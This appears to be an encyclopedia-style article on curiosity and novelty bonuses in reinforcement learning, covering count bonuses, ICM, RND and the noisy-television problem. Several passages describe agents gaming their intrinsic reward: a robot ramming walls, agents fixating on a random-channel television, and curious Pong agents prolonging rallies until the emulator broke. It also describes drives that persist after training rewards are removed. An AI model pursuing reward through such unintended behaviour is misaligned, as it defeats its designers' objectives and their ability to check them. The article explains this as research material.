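# Intrinsic Motivation in Learned Agents: Curiosity Bonuses and What They Do to the Training Objective

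## How a self-generated reward enters an agent's training

Intrinsic motivation, in artificial intelligence, is a family of training methods in which a learning agent computes part or all of its own reward. Most learning agents receive a reward set by a designer or the environment, for example for scoring points in a game, delivering a parcel to the right door or giving a correct answer. An intrinsically motivated agent earns reward for events in its own learning, such as reaching a situation that it predicted badly or has rarely visited. Researchers call the reward for the task extrinsic and the reward that the agent computes for itself intrinsic. They add intrinsic reward mainly to make agents explore, but it also changes what training optimises. This raises the question of whether a designer can still specify, predict and check the agent's objective.

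### Reinforcement learning in brief

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. At each time step the agent observes the state of its environment (its position in a maze, say, or the picture on a game screen), takes an action, receives a number called the reward, and arrives in a new state. The rule by which it picks actions is its policy, nowadays usually a neural network. Training pushes the policy towards a high return, which is the sum of all future rewards with distant ones marked down:

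G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

The discount factor γ, which lies between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the agent gives to later rewards. A reward of 1 that arrives 100 steps later counts as about 0.37 at γ = 0.99, but only about 0.00003 at γ = 0.9.

The value of a state under a given policy is the return an agent can expect if it starts there and follows that policy. Yuan (2022), in *Intrinsically-Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, defines an optimal policy as one whose value in every state is at least as high as any other policy's. A policy is therefore optimal only for a particular reward function, and changing that function may make a different policy optimal.

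An agent starts out ignorant of these values and has to estimate them. Ady, Shariff and colleagues (2022), in *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have*, describe the simplest common method, temporal-difference learning. After each step from state S to state S′, the agent nudges its old estimate V(S) towards what it has just seen:

V(S) ← V(S) + α[R + γV(S′) − V(S)]

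Here α is a small step size. Suppose that every estimate starts at zero and the only reward is behind one distant door. Until the agent reaches that reward, the bracket is always 0 + γ·0 − 0, so no estimate changes. If the door lies beyond twenty junctions with two exits each, and any wrong turn leads back to the start, an agent that turns at random gets through about once in a million attempts. Even then, the estimate rises only for the last state before the door. The estimate for the state before that can't rise until the agent gets that far again.

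This is the sparse-reward problem. Many agents explore with the ε-greedy rule, taking their best-known action most of the time and a random one now and then, which is a very weak way to search for the door. Yuan points out that Q-learning, a standard algorithm, converges on the best policy only if the agent keeps visiting every combination of state and action indefinitely. An agent that explores too little settles early on a local optimum, a policy that small changes do not improve but that may be far from the best.

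Designers could write denser rewards by hand, such as a small reward for each junction. In *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development*, Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007) thought this hopeless for a robot that learns throughout its life, because designers would have to write a separate reward for each of thousands of tasks.

### The combined objective

The usual alternative is one extra term:

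r = r_ext + β·r_int

At every step, the agent receives the reward r = r_ext + β·r_int, where r_ext is the task reward and r_int is the intrinsic reward. The designer picks the weight β, which sets how much the intrinsic reward counts relative to the task reward. The learning rule uses only the total, so a β·r_int of 0.5 counts exactly as much as a task reward of 0.5. Ady and colleagues note that some researchers instead drop r_ext and train on the intrinsic reward alone. Theorists have also studied agents that seek only knowledge.

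*How can we define intrinsic motivation?*, by Oudeyer and Kaplan, defines a reward as intrinsic if it depends on comparing pieces of information with one another, whatever the information is about. A reward computed inside the agent can therefore still be extrinsic. The paper gives the example of a child who does his homework because it will help him get the job he dreams of. His reason is internal, but he is working for a separate outcome. By the same logic, a robot that rewards itself for a full battery has an extrinsic goal, because the reward depends on what the battery reading means. The same intrinsic reward formula works in a maze, a video game or a kitchen, and a surprise earns the same reward whether it comes from a new room or a broken plate.

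What the bonus pays for varies a good deal. Four kinds cover most of the field:

| The agent earns reward for | When it pays | Formula for r_int |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | The agent's model guessed the next observation badly | C·‖predicted − observed‖ |
| Novelty | The agent has seldom met this state | C·(1 − P), or 1/√n on the n-th visit |
| Information gain or learning progress | The agent's beliefs or predictions have just improved | C·(H before − H after), or earlier mean error − recent mean error |
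| Control | The agent's actions strongly affect what it observes later | max I(actions; later observation) |

C is a constant, P the probability the agent assigns to the event, and H the entropy of its beliefs, a measure of uncertainty. I is mutual information, the number of bits the actions convey to the later observation, and the reward built on it is called empowerment. Apart from the 1/√n, the formulas follow Oudeyer and Kaplan, who also describe rewards for improving at goals the agent sets itself. Other surveys divide the field differently. *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (Aubret, Matignon and Hassas, 2022) sorts it into surprise, novelty and skill learning.

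Rewarding prediction error and rewarding learning progress have different effects when outcomes are random. An agent that tosses a fair coin and tries to predict the result will always be wrong about half the time. It will therefore keep receiving a reward for prediction error as long as it keeps tossing, whereas a reward for learning progress stops once it has learned that the coin is fair, because more tosses no longer improve its predictions. Uncertainty that more data would remove is usually called epistemic, and uncertainty that remains because the outcome is random is called aleatoric.

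### What a count bonus pays

The count bonus β/√n, where n is the number of visits to a state, is the easiest of these rewards to work out by hand. With β = 0.05, the bonus is 0.05 on the first visit, 0.035 on the second, 0.025 on the fourth, 0.01 on the twenty-fifth and 0.005 on the hundredth. An agent therefore gets ten times as large a bonus for entering a new state as for visiting a state for the hundredth time. Once it has visited every state many times, the bonus is small everywhere and the task reward dominates.

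The bonus shrinks slowly, though. The bonuses from the first hundred visits to a single state add up to about 0.93, nearly as much as a task reward of 1. The total after n visits is roughly 2β√n, so it grows without limit.

The bonus uses a square root because the likely error in an average of n samples shrinks as 1/√n. The bonus is therefore large where the agent's estimates may still be badly off. Strehl and Littman used a bonus of this form in 2008 to prove a limit on how far an agent's performance falls short of the optimum. Kolter and Ng showed in 2009 that a bonus shrinking as fast as 1/n cannot support that kind of guarantee, because the agent stops exploring too soon. All of this assumes that the environment's rules don't change. If they change in a part of the environment that the agent has already visited a thousand times, a count bonus gives it almost no reason to go back.

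### From monkeys to Montezuma's Revenge

The idea of intrinsic motivation predates the algorithms that use it. In the 1940s, psychologists explained much of behaviour by drives to correct bodily deficits such as hunger, but these drives did not easily account for play. Harlow, who studied monkeys working at puzzles, proposed a separate drive to manipulate objects in 1950, and Montgomery proposed a drive to explore in 1954. White objected in 1959 that exploring, unlike eating, does not correct a bodily deficit. Berlyne argued in the 1960s that novelty, surprise and complexity are attractive in themselves, most strongly at moderate levels. In 1985, Deci and Ryan instead emphasised competence and self-determination.

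Jürgen Schmidhuber brought curiosity into machine learning in a dissertation of 1990 and a series of papers in 1991. His first scheme rewarded a controller whenever its world model, a network that predicts the next input, turned out to be wrong. He expected boredom to follow of its own accord: the model improves, the reward dries up, and the controller moves on. But Schmidhuber (1991), in *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, acknowledged a flaw. Where the environment is partly random the errors never go away, so the controller keeps returning to whatever it cannot predict. (The problem later became known as the noisy-television problem.) His remedy was to pay for the change in the model's expected error, which he wrote as

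r(t) = r_ext(t) + Δo_C(t)

where o_C is the output of a second network that estimates how unreliable the predictions are, and Δo_C is the amount by which one observation lowers that estimate. This is already the combined objective, with β equal to 1. In a test world of 100 states, some of them random, the curious agent's errors about the predictable reactions fell up to ten times faster than under random search. It was a toy experiment, and it measured how good the world model became. It did not measure success at any task.

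Oudeyer and colleagues applied learning progress to a physical robot on a baby's play mat, among objects it could learn to manipulate. Without a preprogrammed order of activities, the robot first spent its time on situations that were easy to learn, then moved on to harder ones, and avoided those where it could learn nothing.

Visit counts had meanwhile been a matter for theorists, and useless on a video screen, where almost every frame is new and almost every count is zero. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, found a way to count anyway. They trained a density model, which assigns each frame a probability based on the frames so far, and read off two numbers for the current frame: its probability ρ before the model trains on it and its probability ρ′ just afterwards. With a real table of N visits in n steps, those numbers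 would be N/n and (N+1)/(n+1). Solving for N gives the pseudo-count:

N̂ = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

If ρ is 0.01 and one more look at the frame doubles it to 0.02, the pseudo-count is 0.98, or about one visit. If ρ rises only to 0.0101, the pseudo-count is 99. A frame counts as familiar when the model learns almost nothing from seeing it again, so the pseudo-count is tied to learning. Bellemare and colleagues proved that, for a broad class of density models, the information gain from a frame never exceeds 1/N̂.

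"Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation" (Bellemare et al., 2016) tested the bonus β(N̂ + 0.01)^(−1/2) on Atari games, where N̂ is a frame's pseudo-count and β = 0.05. A completely new frame earns a bonus of 0.5, and a frame with a pseudo-count of one earns about 0.05. The most prominent result was on Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many traps and almost no rewards, on which most earlier agents had averaged close to zero. Within 50 million frames, the agent consistently got through 15 of the 24 rooms in the first level, and one run reached a steady 6,600 points by 100 million frames. The gains across a wider set of games were smaller. Adding the bonus to another algorithm, A3C, reduced the number of games in which the agent did not clearly beat random play from 15 to 10 out of 60.

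The accuracy of a pseudo-count depends on its density model. In Freeway, a game about getting a chicken across a road, the agent visited its start position about 140,000 times and the far side 1,285 times. The pseudo-counts ranked the two positions correctly, but they were a fraction of the true counts and in the wrong ratio. The follow-up, *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017), stresses that the method depends heavily on assumptions about the model, such as that its learning slows over time. The choice of model also determines which frames count as similar, and therefore what the agent is rewarded for, although this choice does not appear in the bonus formula.

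### A loose resemblance to curiosity

According to Ady and colleagues, intrinsic reward has little to do with curiosity in people. Someone halfway through a detective story reads on to learn one particular fact, and once she knows who did it, she does not buy the same book again. An intrinsic reward encourages the agent to stay in an interesting state, or return to it, until the reward wears off. The reward also arrives late, because the agent collects it only after the observation, when the thing is no longer new. And an agent can use up the bonus near the edge of unexplored territory, wander off and never return, a failure known as detachment. The combined objective adds the curiosity bonus to the task reward, but Ady and colleagues cite evidence that in people reward and curiosity do not simply add up, and that reward can even weaken curiosity.

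They grant that intrinsic rewards have been very useful for exploration, and psychology has no settled account of curiosity to compare them with. Sun, Qian and Miao (2022), in *From Psychological Curiosity to Artificial Curiosity*, call the research on human curiosity "inconclusive and often contradictory". Oudeyer and Kaplan (2007), in *What is intrinsic motivation?*, had already complained that the psychological theories were too vague to implement. So the word "curious" is a poor guide to what an agent will do, which depends on which behavior earns the reward and where the agent can get it.

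### Three places where an objective can be hidden

Reward hacking means earning high reward through behaviour the designer did not want. Some early examples involved intrinsic rewards. Oudeyer and colleagues warned that a robot rewarded for prediction error might learn to run fast into a wall, because it cannot predict the bounce. They considered such behaviour useless for learning and sometimes dangerous.

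Rewarding learning progress does not automatically help, because a robot's prediction error can fall without the robot learning anything. If progress is measured the obvious way, by subtracting the robot's recent error from its error a little earlier, the robot gets a large reward for turning from a leaf in the wind, which it predicts badly, to a white wall, which it predicts perfectly. Oudeyer and colleagues fixed this by comparing errors only within groups of similar situations.

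In both cases anyone could have read the whole reward in a few lines of code, but the code alone didn't show which behaviour would earn the most, because that also depended on walls, leaves and the limits of the robot's predictor. An objective can therefore be hidden in the **unforeseen consequences of a bonus in plain code**. To find it, an inspector has to work out or simulate what a capable agent would do with that bonus in that environment.

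Some designers train a neural network to produce the reward instead of writing the reward themselves, for example by fitting the network to human judgements. The network takes in a situation and outputs a number, so the objective is in the **parameters of a learned reward function**. An inspector can compute the network's score for any situation, but no line of code states what it rewards. This makes the reward itself hard to understand, in addition to its unforeseen consequences.

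Finally, intrinsic motivation may lie in the policy itself. A trained policy runs without the reward used to train it, but training may leave it with a **learned drive**, a tendency to pursue something for its own sake whether or not doing so is still rewarded.

A cleaning robot that keeps opening cupboards could have acquired the habit in several ways. Its code may contain a count bonus that rewards rarely seen camera images, and opening a cupboard is an easy way to get new ones. A reward network fitted to people's ratings of tidy rooms may happen to give high scores to open doors. Or the engineers may have removed the bonus months ago and continued training on the cleaning reward alone, but the habit survived. In that last case, the current reward contains nothing about cupboards, so an inspector has to examine the policy itself, through its behaviour or its internal workings.

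## Prediction-error curiosity in 54 test environments and a maze with a television

The best-known curiosity bonus is the Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM), from *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017). Its formula fits on one line but includes a neural network that keeps changing during training. Like Schmidhuber's first scheme, ICM rewards an agent for failing to predict the results of its own actions, but it differs in what the agent has to predict.

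An agent watching a tree in a breeze cannot predict how each leaf will move, so a bonus for errors in predicting pixels would keep rewarding it for watching the leaves. Pathak and colleagues divided the sources of change in an agent's observations into things the agent controls, things it cannot control but that can affect it (such as a car driven by someone else), and things it neither controls nor is affected by, such as the leaves. They wanted the agent to predict a summary of each image that kept the car and left out the leaves.

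### How the module computes its reward

The module uses three networks to process one step of experience at a time. Each step consists of an observation s, the action a that the agent then took, and the next observation s′.

1. The encoder, φ, turns each observation into 288 numbers, called features.
2. The inverse model takes φ(s) and φ(s′) and guesses which action the agent took between them.
3. The forward model takes φ(s) and a and predicts φ(s′).

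The reward is the forward model's squared error, multiplied by a constant:

r_int = (η/2)·‖φ̂(s′) − φ(s′)‖²

Here φ̂(s′) is the prediction and η scales the reward. If there were two features instead of 288, a prediction of (0.2, 0.5) and an outcome of (0.6, 0.2) would give a squared distance of 0.16 + 0.09 = 0.25 and a reward of 0.125η.

The encoder's features leave out the leaves because training the inverse model also trains the encoder to keep whatever helps identify the action. When the agent turns left, the walls slide to the right of the picture, so the features have to reflect where the walls are. The leaves move the same way whichever button the agent presses, so tracking them would not help the inverse model guess the action. The forward model therefore never has to predict the leaves, and watching them should earn no curiosity reward. The inverse model also keeps the encoder from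 turning every picture into the same 288 numbers, which would bring the forward model's error to zero but leave the inverse model with no information about the action.

However, an oncoming car doesn't reveal which button the agent pressed either, so the features may not represent it, although Pathak and colleagues wanted them to. Whether an object earns the agent a reward depends on what the encoder has learned by then, which an engineer can't determine from the formula.

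### Results in Doom and Super Mario

Pathak and colleagues ran their first tests in VizDoom, a research version of the shooter Doom, on a map of nine rooms. The environment's only reward was +1 for finding a vest within 2,100 steps. They compared a standard learning algorithm, A3C, with two curious versions of it, one using ICM and the other a bonus for pixel error. When the agents started in a room 270 steps from the vest by the shortest route, plain A3C failed and both curious agents learned the task. From 350 steps away, only the ICM agent ever succeeded. It got a perfect score in 66% of runs, presumably two out of three, since each learning curve came from three runs.

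They then replaced 40% of the picture with white noise. Starting from the 270-step room, the ICM agent still reached a perfect score, while the pixel version struggled. They also replaced the curiosity reward with random numbers, and no agent found the vest, so adding just any extra reward was not enough.

In Super Mario Bros., the agent crossed more than 30% of the first level and learned to dodge and kill enemies without any reward from the game. Pathak and colleagues suggest that it learned to survive because dying early would confine it to a small part of the game, which soon becomes predictable. A pit 38% of the way through the level stopped the agent, because jumping it takes a precise sequence of 15 to 20 key presses. An agent that always falls in gets no evidence that anything lies beyond the pit.

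Further training on curiosity alone could help or hurt. The policy from Level 1 covered an average distance of only 32 on Level 2, which has a different colour scheme, but 466 after more training there. On Level 3, the Level 1 policy covered 319 when Pathak and colleagues ran it unchanged, and 98 after more training. The agent had reached a spot it could not get past, and once everything before that spot had become predictable, it had almost no reward left to learn from. Its behaviour slowly degenerated, which Pathak and colleagues compare to boredom.

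### Fifty-four environments without a score

A year later, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), a team that included Pathak, ran the same experiment on a much larger scale. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* used 54 environments: 48 Atari games, Super Mario Bros., two simulated-robot tasks, a two-player version of Pong and two 3D mazes. In the games, the agents trained on curiosity alone, and the researchers used the score only to evaluate them.

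The study also compared four kinds of features for the forward model to predict:

- raw pixels, which lose nothing but are full of irrelevant detail;
- random features, from an encoder with random weights that never trains;
- features from a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress pictures and reconstruct them;
- inverse-dynamics features, the kind that ICM uses.

Burda and colleagues wanted features to be compact, to contain everything important, and to be stable. Stability matters because the reward for the same event changes whenever the encoder changes. None of the four kinds of features clearly meets all three criteria. Random features are perfectly stable but may miss something important, and inverse-dynamics features may miss anything the agent cannot immediately affect.

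Pixels did badly everywhere. The autoencoder did reasonably well but was somewhat unstable, so only inverse-dynamics features and random features were tested on the whole Atari set. Agents with inverse-dynamics features collected more points than a randomly acting agent in 75% of the games, and those with random features in 70%. (An appendix caption gives 71% and 67%, for most of the training process.) Random play is easy to beat, but some of the scores were comparable to those of agents trained on the score itself.

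The theory behind ICM doesn't easily explain the small gap between random and inverse-dynamics features. If curiosity worked because the encoder ignored details the agent can't control, such as moving leaves, an untrained encoder should have done much worse. Burda and colleagues suspect the gap is small because Atari images are not very complex. Learned features did look better when agents were moved to new Mario levels. Both kinds transferred to a level that looked similar, but only inverse-dynamics features transferred to one with a different colour scheme.

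More computing power helped a good deal. With 2,048 copies of the Mario game running in parallel instead of 128, the curious agent discovered 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses.

### Why the agents never learned that a game had ended

Learning algorithms usually receive a signal when an episode ends, which in many games means that the player has died, and they count no reward after that point. If every step gives a positive reward, the agent learns to stay alive from this signal alone, which is often most of the task. Burda and colleagues point out that in Breakout, a reward of +1 for every step survived is enough to get a high score. If the reward per step were negative, the agent would try to die as fast as possible.

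They therefore removed the signal, because it would have given the agent information about the designer's task even though it was not called a reward. The agent's sum of future rewards then continued past each death into the next game. Dying still reduced the agent's curiosity reward, since it returned the agent to an opening scene it had seen many times and could predict well.

Breakout shows how this produces points. The player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. Each brick knocked out scores points and changes the pattern of the wall, which gets more complicated as the game goes on, so the forward model keeps making errors and the agent keeps earning its bonus. Running out of lives restores the familiar, complete wall. The agent learned to keep the ball in play because that kept the pictures changing, scoring points as a by-product.

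In Pong, the curious agent's games against the built-in opponent kept getting longer while its score levelled off, because it was prolonging rallies rather than trying to win them. Burda and colleagues then had curious agents control both paddles. The two agents learned to keep the rally going, whereas agents trained to win would each try to end it. The rallies eventually became so long that the Atari emulator reached a limit, began cycling through random background colours and stopped responding, and the policy broke down.

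### Do game designers reward what is interesting?

Burda and colleagues call the high scores unexpected and suggest that game designers are good at leading players from one interesting thing to the next, so the points tend to be where the new experiences are. If so, the agreement between curiosity and score depends on the game, and the same bonus should do well in some games and badly in others.

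In several games, including Atlantis and Ice Hockey, curious agents did worse than random play, and in some they seemed almost to be minimising the score. Burda and colleagues suggest that the score may have little to do with exploring, or that the agent may explore badly. Only the first possibility supports their explanation.

Matusch, Ba and Hafner (2020) provide a more direct check in *Evaluating Agents without Rewards*. They recorded up to seven kinds of agent in three Atari games and Minecraft, 26 combinations in all, and afterwards scored each one on several measures. Input entropy, which is high if an agent has seen many different screens about equally often, correlated at 0.54 with task reward and at 0.89 with similarity to human players. Information gain correlated with them at 0.49 and 0.79. Task reward correlated with human similarity at only 0.67.

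We would expect roughly this if designers build games around what people find interesting and the score tracks that interest only loosely. But the evidence is thin. Matusch and colleagues measured human similarity by the overlap between the screens that agents and people had reached, and an agent that reaches more screens will often do better on both that measure and input entropy. The sample also included an agent that did nothing, which came last on every measure and so raised all the correlations. The study did not measure prediction error.

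A cleaner test would keep the task, the agent and the bonus the same and change one thing in the environment. Burda and colleagues did this in one of their mazes, though for a different purpose.

### The maze with a television

The maze had nine rooms. The agent started in the room furthest from the goal and could move forward, turn 15 degrees left or right, or do nothing. Reaching the goal earned a reward of +1. With that reward alone, the agent did not find the goal in any trial. With a curiosity bonus added, it typically learned to reach the goal every time.

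The researchers then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an extra action that switched it to a random channel. With the television, the learning curves for both random features and inverse-dynamics features rose far more slowly than without it. After much longer training, some agents learned to reach the goal consistently. The objective still included the reward for reaching the goal, so the television could delay the task without necessarily replacing it.

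A small bonus can compete with a large reward if it never runs out. Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.99 and changing channels gives a weighted bonus of 0.01 per step. If the agent changes channels forever, the discounted bonuses add up to 0.01/(1 − 0.99) = 1, the same as the reward for reaching the goal. A goal 100 steps away is worth only 0.37 to the agent now, so by this arithmetic it should keep changing channels.

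ICM's features had coped with white noise over 40% of the picture, but they failed here because the agent operates the television, whereas it could not affect the white noise. To recognise that the agent pressed the channel button, the inverse model needs features that show the screen changing, and the forward model cannot predict features that distinguish one channel from another. Separating what the agent controls from what it doesn't therefore fails to filter out randomness when the agent controls its source. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) calls the first case "state noise" and the television case "action-triggered noise".

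### Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty

The bonus pays for the whole prediction error, which has two parts. For a squared error and a random outcome, the average works out as

expected error = (prediction − true average)² + variance of the outcome

The squared difference is the epistemic part of the expected error, and the variance is the aleatoric part. For the fair coin, with heads as 1 and tails as 0, a model that starts out predicting 0.9 has an expected error of 0.16 + 0.25 = 0.41. Once it has learned to predict 0.5, the error stays at 0.25, whereas the agent gets no bonus for a door that the model has learned to predict.

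Burda and colleagues point out that this can happen even when the world isn't truly random, because a poor learning algorithm, too small a model or a partial view of the scene will also leave errors that never go away. What can be learned therefore depends partly on the learner. Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019), in *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement*, give the example of a robot arm with a bunch of keys. The keys obey ordinary mechanics, but predicting where each one will swing is so hard that the robot could keep playing with them indefinitely.

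### Paying for progress

Schmidhuber's 1991 remedy was to reward the agent for improving its model. In 2017 Pathak and colleagues dismissed this approach because nobody knew a computationally feasible way to measure learning progress on images.

Measuring it badly can be worse than not measuring it. Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, built a grid of 900 cells, each of which shows the agent a picture of 200 black or white pixels. In one half of the grid a cell always shows the same picture, and in the other half it shows a fresh random one on every visit. After 35,000 steps they measured how well each agent's model predicted the learnable half:

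| Reward | Final error (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Raw prediction error | 7.11 |
| Visit count | 5.59 |
| Learning progress over one training step | 2.94 |
| None (random movement) | 2.35 |
| Error above a learned noise floor | 1.86 |
| Error above the true noise floor | 1.74 |

A model that predicted 0.5 for every pixel would have an error of 7.07, so the agent rewarded for raw prediction error had learned nothing useful about the half where learning was possible. One-step progress, which compares the error on a single observation before and after a single update, is so noisy that the agent using it did worse than one moving at random, though random movement works well here because the grid has no obstacles.

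Bhaskara and Wang's own method trains a second network, the critic, to predict the error that will be left once the model has learned all it can. The agent receives only the excess:

r_int = current error − predicted final error

On a random cell, both terms settle at about 7.07 and the reward disappears. If the critic's estimate of the floor is too low, the agent keeps returning to that cell, and each visit provides another example for correcting the estimate. The estimate came within 5% of the true floor on the random cells after about 400 steps. The agent spent 71% of its last 5,000 steps in the learnable half, compared with 43% for random movement and 95% for an agent given the true floor.

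Bhaskara and Wang acknowledge that they tested the method in only one grid world and on nothing larger. The predicted floor also includes any error the model is too small to remove. They consider this an efficient use of limited capacity, and it would get the robot away from its keys. But it also means that two agents with the same reward formula and different models will be rewarded for exploring different things.

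Hou and colleagues describe a version that works on images. One network predicts the next observation, and a second predicts how wrong the first network's previous version would have been in the same situation. The reward is the natural log of the old error minus the natural log of the new one. The agent receives ln 2, or about 0.69, at a door where the error has fallen from 0.20 to 0.10, and nothing at the television if the error there has stayed at 0.25.

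They tested it in MountainCar, a standard problem about driving a car out of a valley, with an added action that froze the car and showed the agent random numbers. The table gives the share of the possible states that each agent visited:

| What the bonus pays for | Without noise | With noise | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error in inverse-dynamics features | 90.9% | 12.8% | 85.9% |
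| Disagreement among several models | 91.2% | 61.0% | 33.1% |
| Learning progress | 76.5% | 67.0% | 12.4% |

Learning progress lost the least performance when noise was added, but it performed worst of the three methods without noise. Under noise, it beat disagreement by less than the spread between its own runs. Hou and colleagues modified Atari games so that pressing a button with no function in the game replaced the screen with a random photograph. Their agent's score in Space Invaders fell by 3.9%, while the method that had done best without the photographs lost its entire score.

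They also prove that the reward is zero exactly when the model has gained no information. The proof assumes, among other things, that the amount of random noise is the same everywhere, and a television in an otherwise predictable maze clearly violates this assumption.

### Disagreement and information gain

Another way to avoid the television is to reward the agent when several models disagree about an outcome, whatever the outcome turns out to be. In their 2019 paper, Pathak and colleagues trained five forward models from different starting weights, each on a different random sample of the agent's experience, and used the variance of their predictions as the reward. Early on, five models of the coin might predict 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8, a variance of 0.04. After enough tosses they all predict 0.5 and the variance is zero, although each model is still wrong about every toss. In ordinary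 Atari games the method did about as well as prediction error or slightly better. The agent can also calculate this reward before it acts, because the formula doesn't contain the next observation. However, the method requires training five models, and noise can still attract the agent until they converge, which may be why coverage in MountainCar fell by a third.

Bayesian information gain puts the same idea on a firmer footing. The agent keeps a probability distribution over possible models of the world, and its reward is the amount by which an observation is expected to narrow that distribution:

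expected gain = entropy of the averaged prediction − average entropy of each model's prediction

If one model is certain of heads and another is certain of tails, their average prediction is 50–50, with an entropy of 1 bit. Each model alone has an entropy of 0, so the expected information gain from a toss is 1 − 0 = 1 bit. If both models predict 50–50, the gain is 1 − 1 = 0. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2025) shows that for an ensemble of probabilistic models, this quantity measures their disagreement. This is useful because calculating the exact distribution takes too much computation for large neural networks.

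Caron and colleagues also prove that the information gain from a transition goes to zero as the agent learns the dynamics, so the value of each state converges to its value under the task reward alone. Prediction error has no such guarantee. The proof requires the agent's initial beliefs to allow for the true dynamics, and holds only in the limit of unlimited data. For one class of models they derive a rate, n^(−1/(2 + d/α)), where n is the number of observations, d the number of input dimensions and α the smoothness of the dynamics. Halving the bound takes 16 times as much data when d/α = 2 and about 1,000 times as much when d/α = 8.

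Other recent methods have had mixed results with televisions and other sources of noise. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) found that agents using random network distillation, a novelty bonus, spent two to four times as long in a television room as agents trained to reach a goal. *Temporal Representations for Exploration* (2026) used a bonus based on learned features of how states follow one another in time. Its agent visited every state of a large grid despite a noisy region.

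All of these tests use a television that shows noise or random pictures. If the television instead played ten thousand different films in a fixed order, every frame could be learned. An agent rewarded for information gain could watch for a very long time before the bonus ran out, and its model would improve throughout.

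## Random network distillation in Montezuma's Revenge

Random network distillation (RND) is a novelty bonus that rewards an agent for reaching game screens unlike those it has already seen. Burda, Edwards and colleagues proposed it in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018) because they wanted a bonus as simple as prediction error that would not attract agents to unpredictable noise, such as a television showing random images. They tested it mainly on Montezuma's Revenge.

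### Why the game was so hard

Each level of Montezuma's Revenge has 24 rooms, with skulls, laser gates and disappearing bridges between the player and the next reward. Even a perfect player goes hundreds of steps without scoring. Random play is barely enough to get an agent started. It picks up the key in the first room once every few hundred thousand steps and leaves the room once every few million. Agents without an exploration bonus could reliably reach about 2,500 points. The best run with pseudo-counts had reached 6,600, which several later methods matched but did not beat. Only agents that learned from expert demonstrations did clearly better.

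The first level is also hard for an agent that takes rewards as they come. It has four keys and six doors. Any key opens any door, but each key works only once, and the last room lies behind two doors. To finish the level, the agent has to save keys by leaving two easier doors closed and give up the points for opening them.

### Copying a random network

RND uses two networks. The target network starts with random weights and never trains. It turns each screen into a list of numbers that mean nothing in particular but are always the same for the same screen. The predictor network trains on the screens the agent has visited and learns to output the same numbers. (Distillation is the usual term for training one network to copy another.) The bonus for reaching a screen s′ is the predictor's squared error:

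r_int = ‖f̂(s′) − f(s′)‖²

Here f is the target and f̂ is the predictor. Suppose the target outputs (1.0, −0.5) for a certain room. If the predictor outputs (0.4, 0.3) on the first visit, the bonus is 0.36 + 0.64 = 1.00. If it outputs (0.9, −0.4) after many visits, the bonus is 0.02.

Burda, Edwards and their colleagues tested the idea on images of handwritten digits. They trained a predictor on a mixture of zeros and a second digit, then measured its error on new images of the second digit. The error fell as the number of training examples of that digit rose, so the error behaves roughly like a count-based bonus.

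Burda and colleagues trace prediction errors to four sources: too few similar examples, random outcomes, a predictor that lacks information or capacity, and training that fails to find the best possible predictor. A novelty bonus should reward only errors from the first source. RND removes errors caused by randomness and by the predictor's limits, because the target's output is deterministic and the designer can choose a target that the predictor can copy. Imperfect training can still cause errors.

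To test how much this matters, the team changed only the agent's predictor, making it guess features of the next screen from the current screen and action. This agent kept moving back and forth between two rooms. The game was set to repeat the previous action a quarter of the time, so an agent at the edge of a room could not predict which room it would be in next, and its bonus there never ran out.

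RND gives the predictor a deterministic target, but the environment can still produce an endless supply of new screens. Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues (2020), in *Never Give Up*, put an RND agent in mazes whose walls changed colour at random on every step. The agent learned to avoid the walls, because touching one ended the episode, but it did not explore. Stepping back and forth between two squares was enough to produce new screens. The 2025 study in which RND agents lingered in a television room is consistent with this result.

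An opposite worry is that the predictor might learn to copy the target everywhere, even on screens the agent has never reached, so the agent would get no bonus for reaching them. Burda and colleagues took the digit test as evidence that ordinary training doesn't generalise that far. But Pecháč, Chovanec and Farkaš (2023) found in *Self-supervised network distillation* that RND's bonus fades as the predictor adapts and barely responds to small changes on the screen. Their version also trains the target, so that similar screens get more distinct outputs, and it completed the first level. They believed no intrinsic-motivation method had done so before, although the RND paper reports that RND occasionally did.

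### What normalisation does to the reward

Because the typical prediction error varies between games and during training, Burda and colleagues divide the bonus by a running estimate of the standard deviation of the intrinsic returns. They also rescale the screens the two networks receive by subtracting a running mean, dividing by a running standard deviation and clipping the result to between −5 and 5. The target network's weights are frozen, so it cannot adapt to the game, and without this rescaling its outputs might hardly differ between screens.

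Dividing by a running estimate keeps the bonus on a steady scale, but it makes the reward for a given error depend on the agent's experience so far. Calculating the bonus the agent received for entering a particular room therefore requires the training history as well as the formula and β.

The default settings give the task reward a coefficient of 2 and the bonus a coefficient of 1, which amounts to β = 0.5. The paper does not derive this ratio from any property of the game. The settings also clip the task reward to between −1 and 1, so a large reward counts no more than a small one.

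### Two value heads and the end of the game

Burda and colleagues gave the network that estimates the value of a state two outputs, or heads, one for future task reward (V_E) and one for future bonuses (V_I). Since a return is only a sum, the agent can add the two:

V = V_E + V_I

Separate heads allow each kind of reward to have its own discount factor and its own rule about what happens at "game over".

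The sum of future bonuses continues into the next game, as in the study of 54 environments. Burda and colleagues give the example of a player, Alice, attempting a difficult jump towards what may be a secret room. If her future reward dropped to zero whenever she died, she would be too cautious to try.

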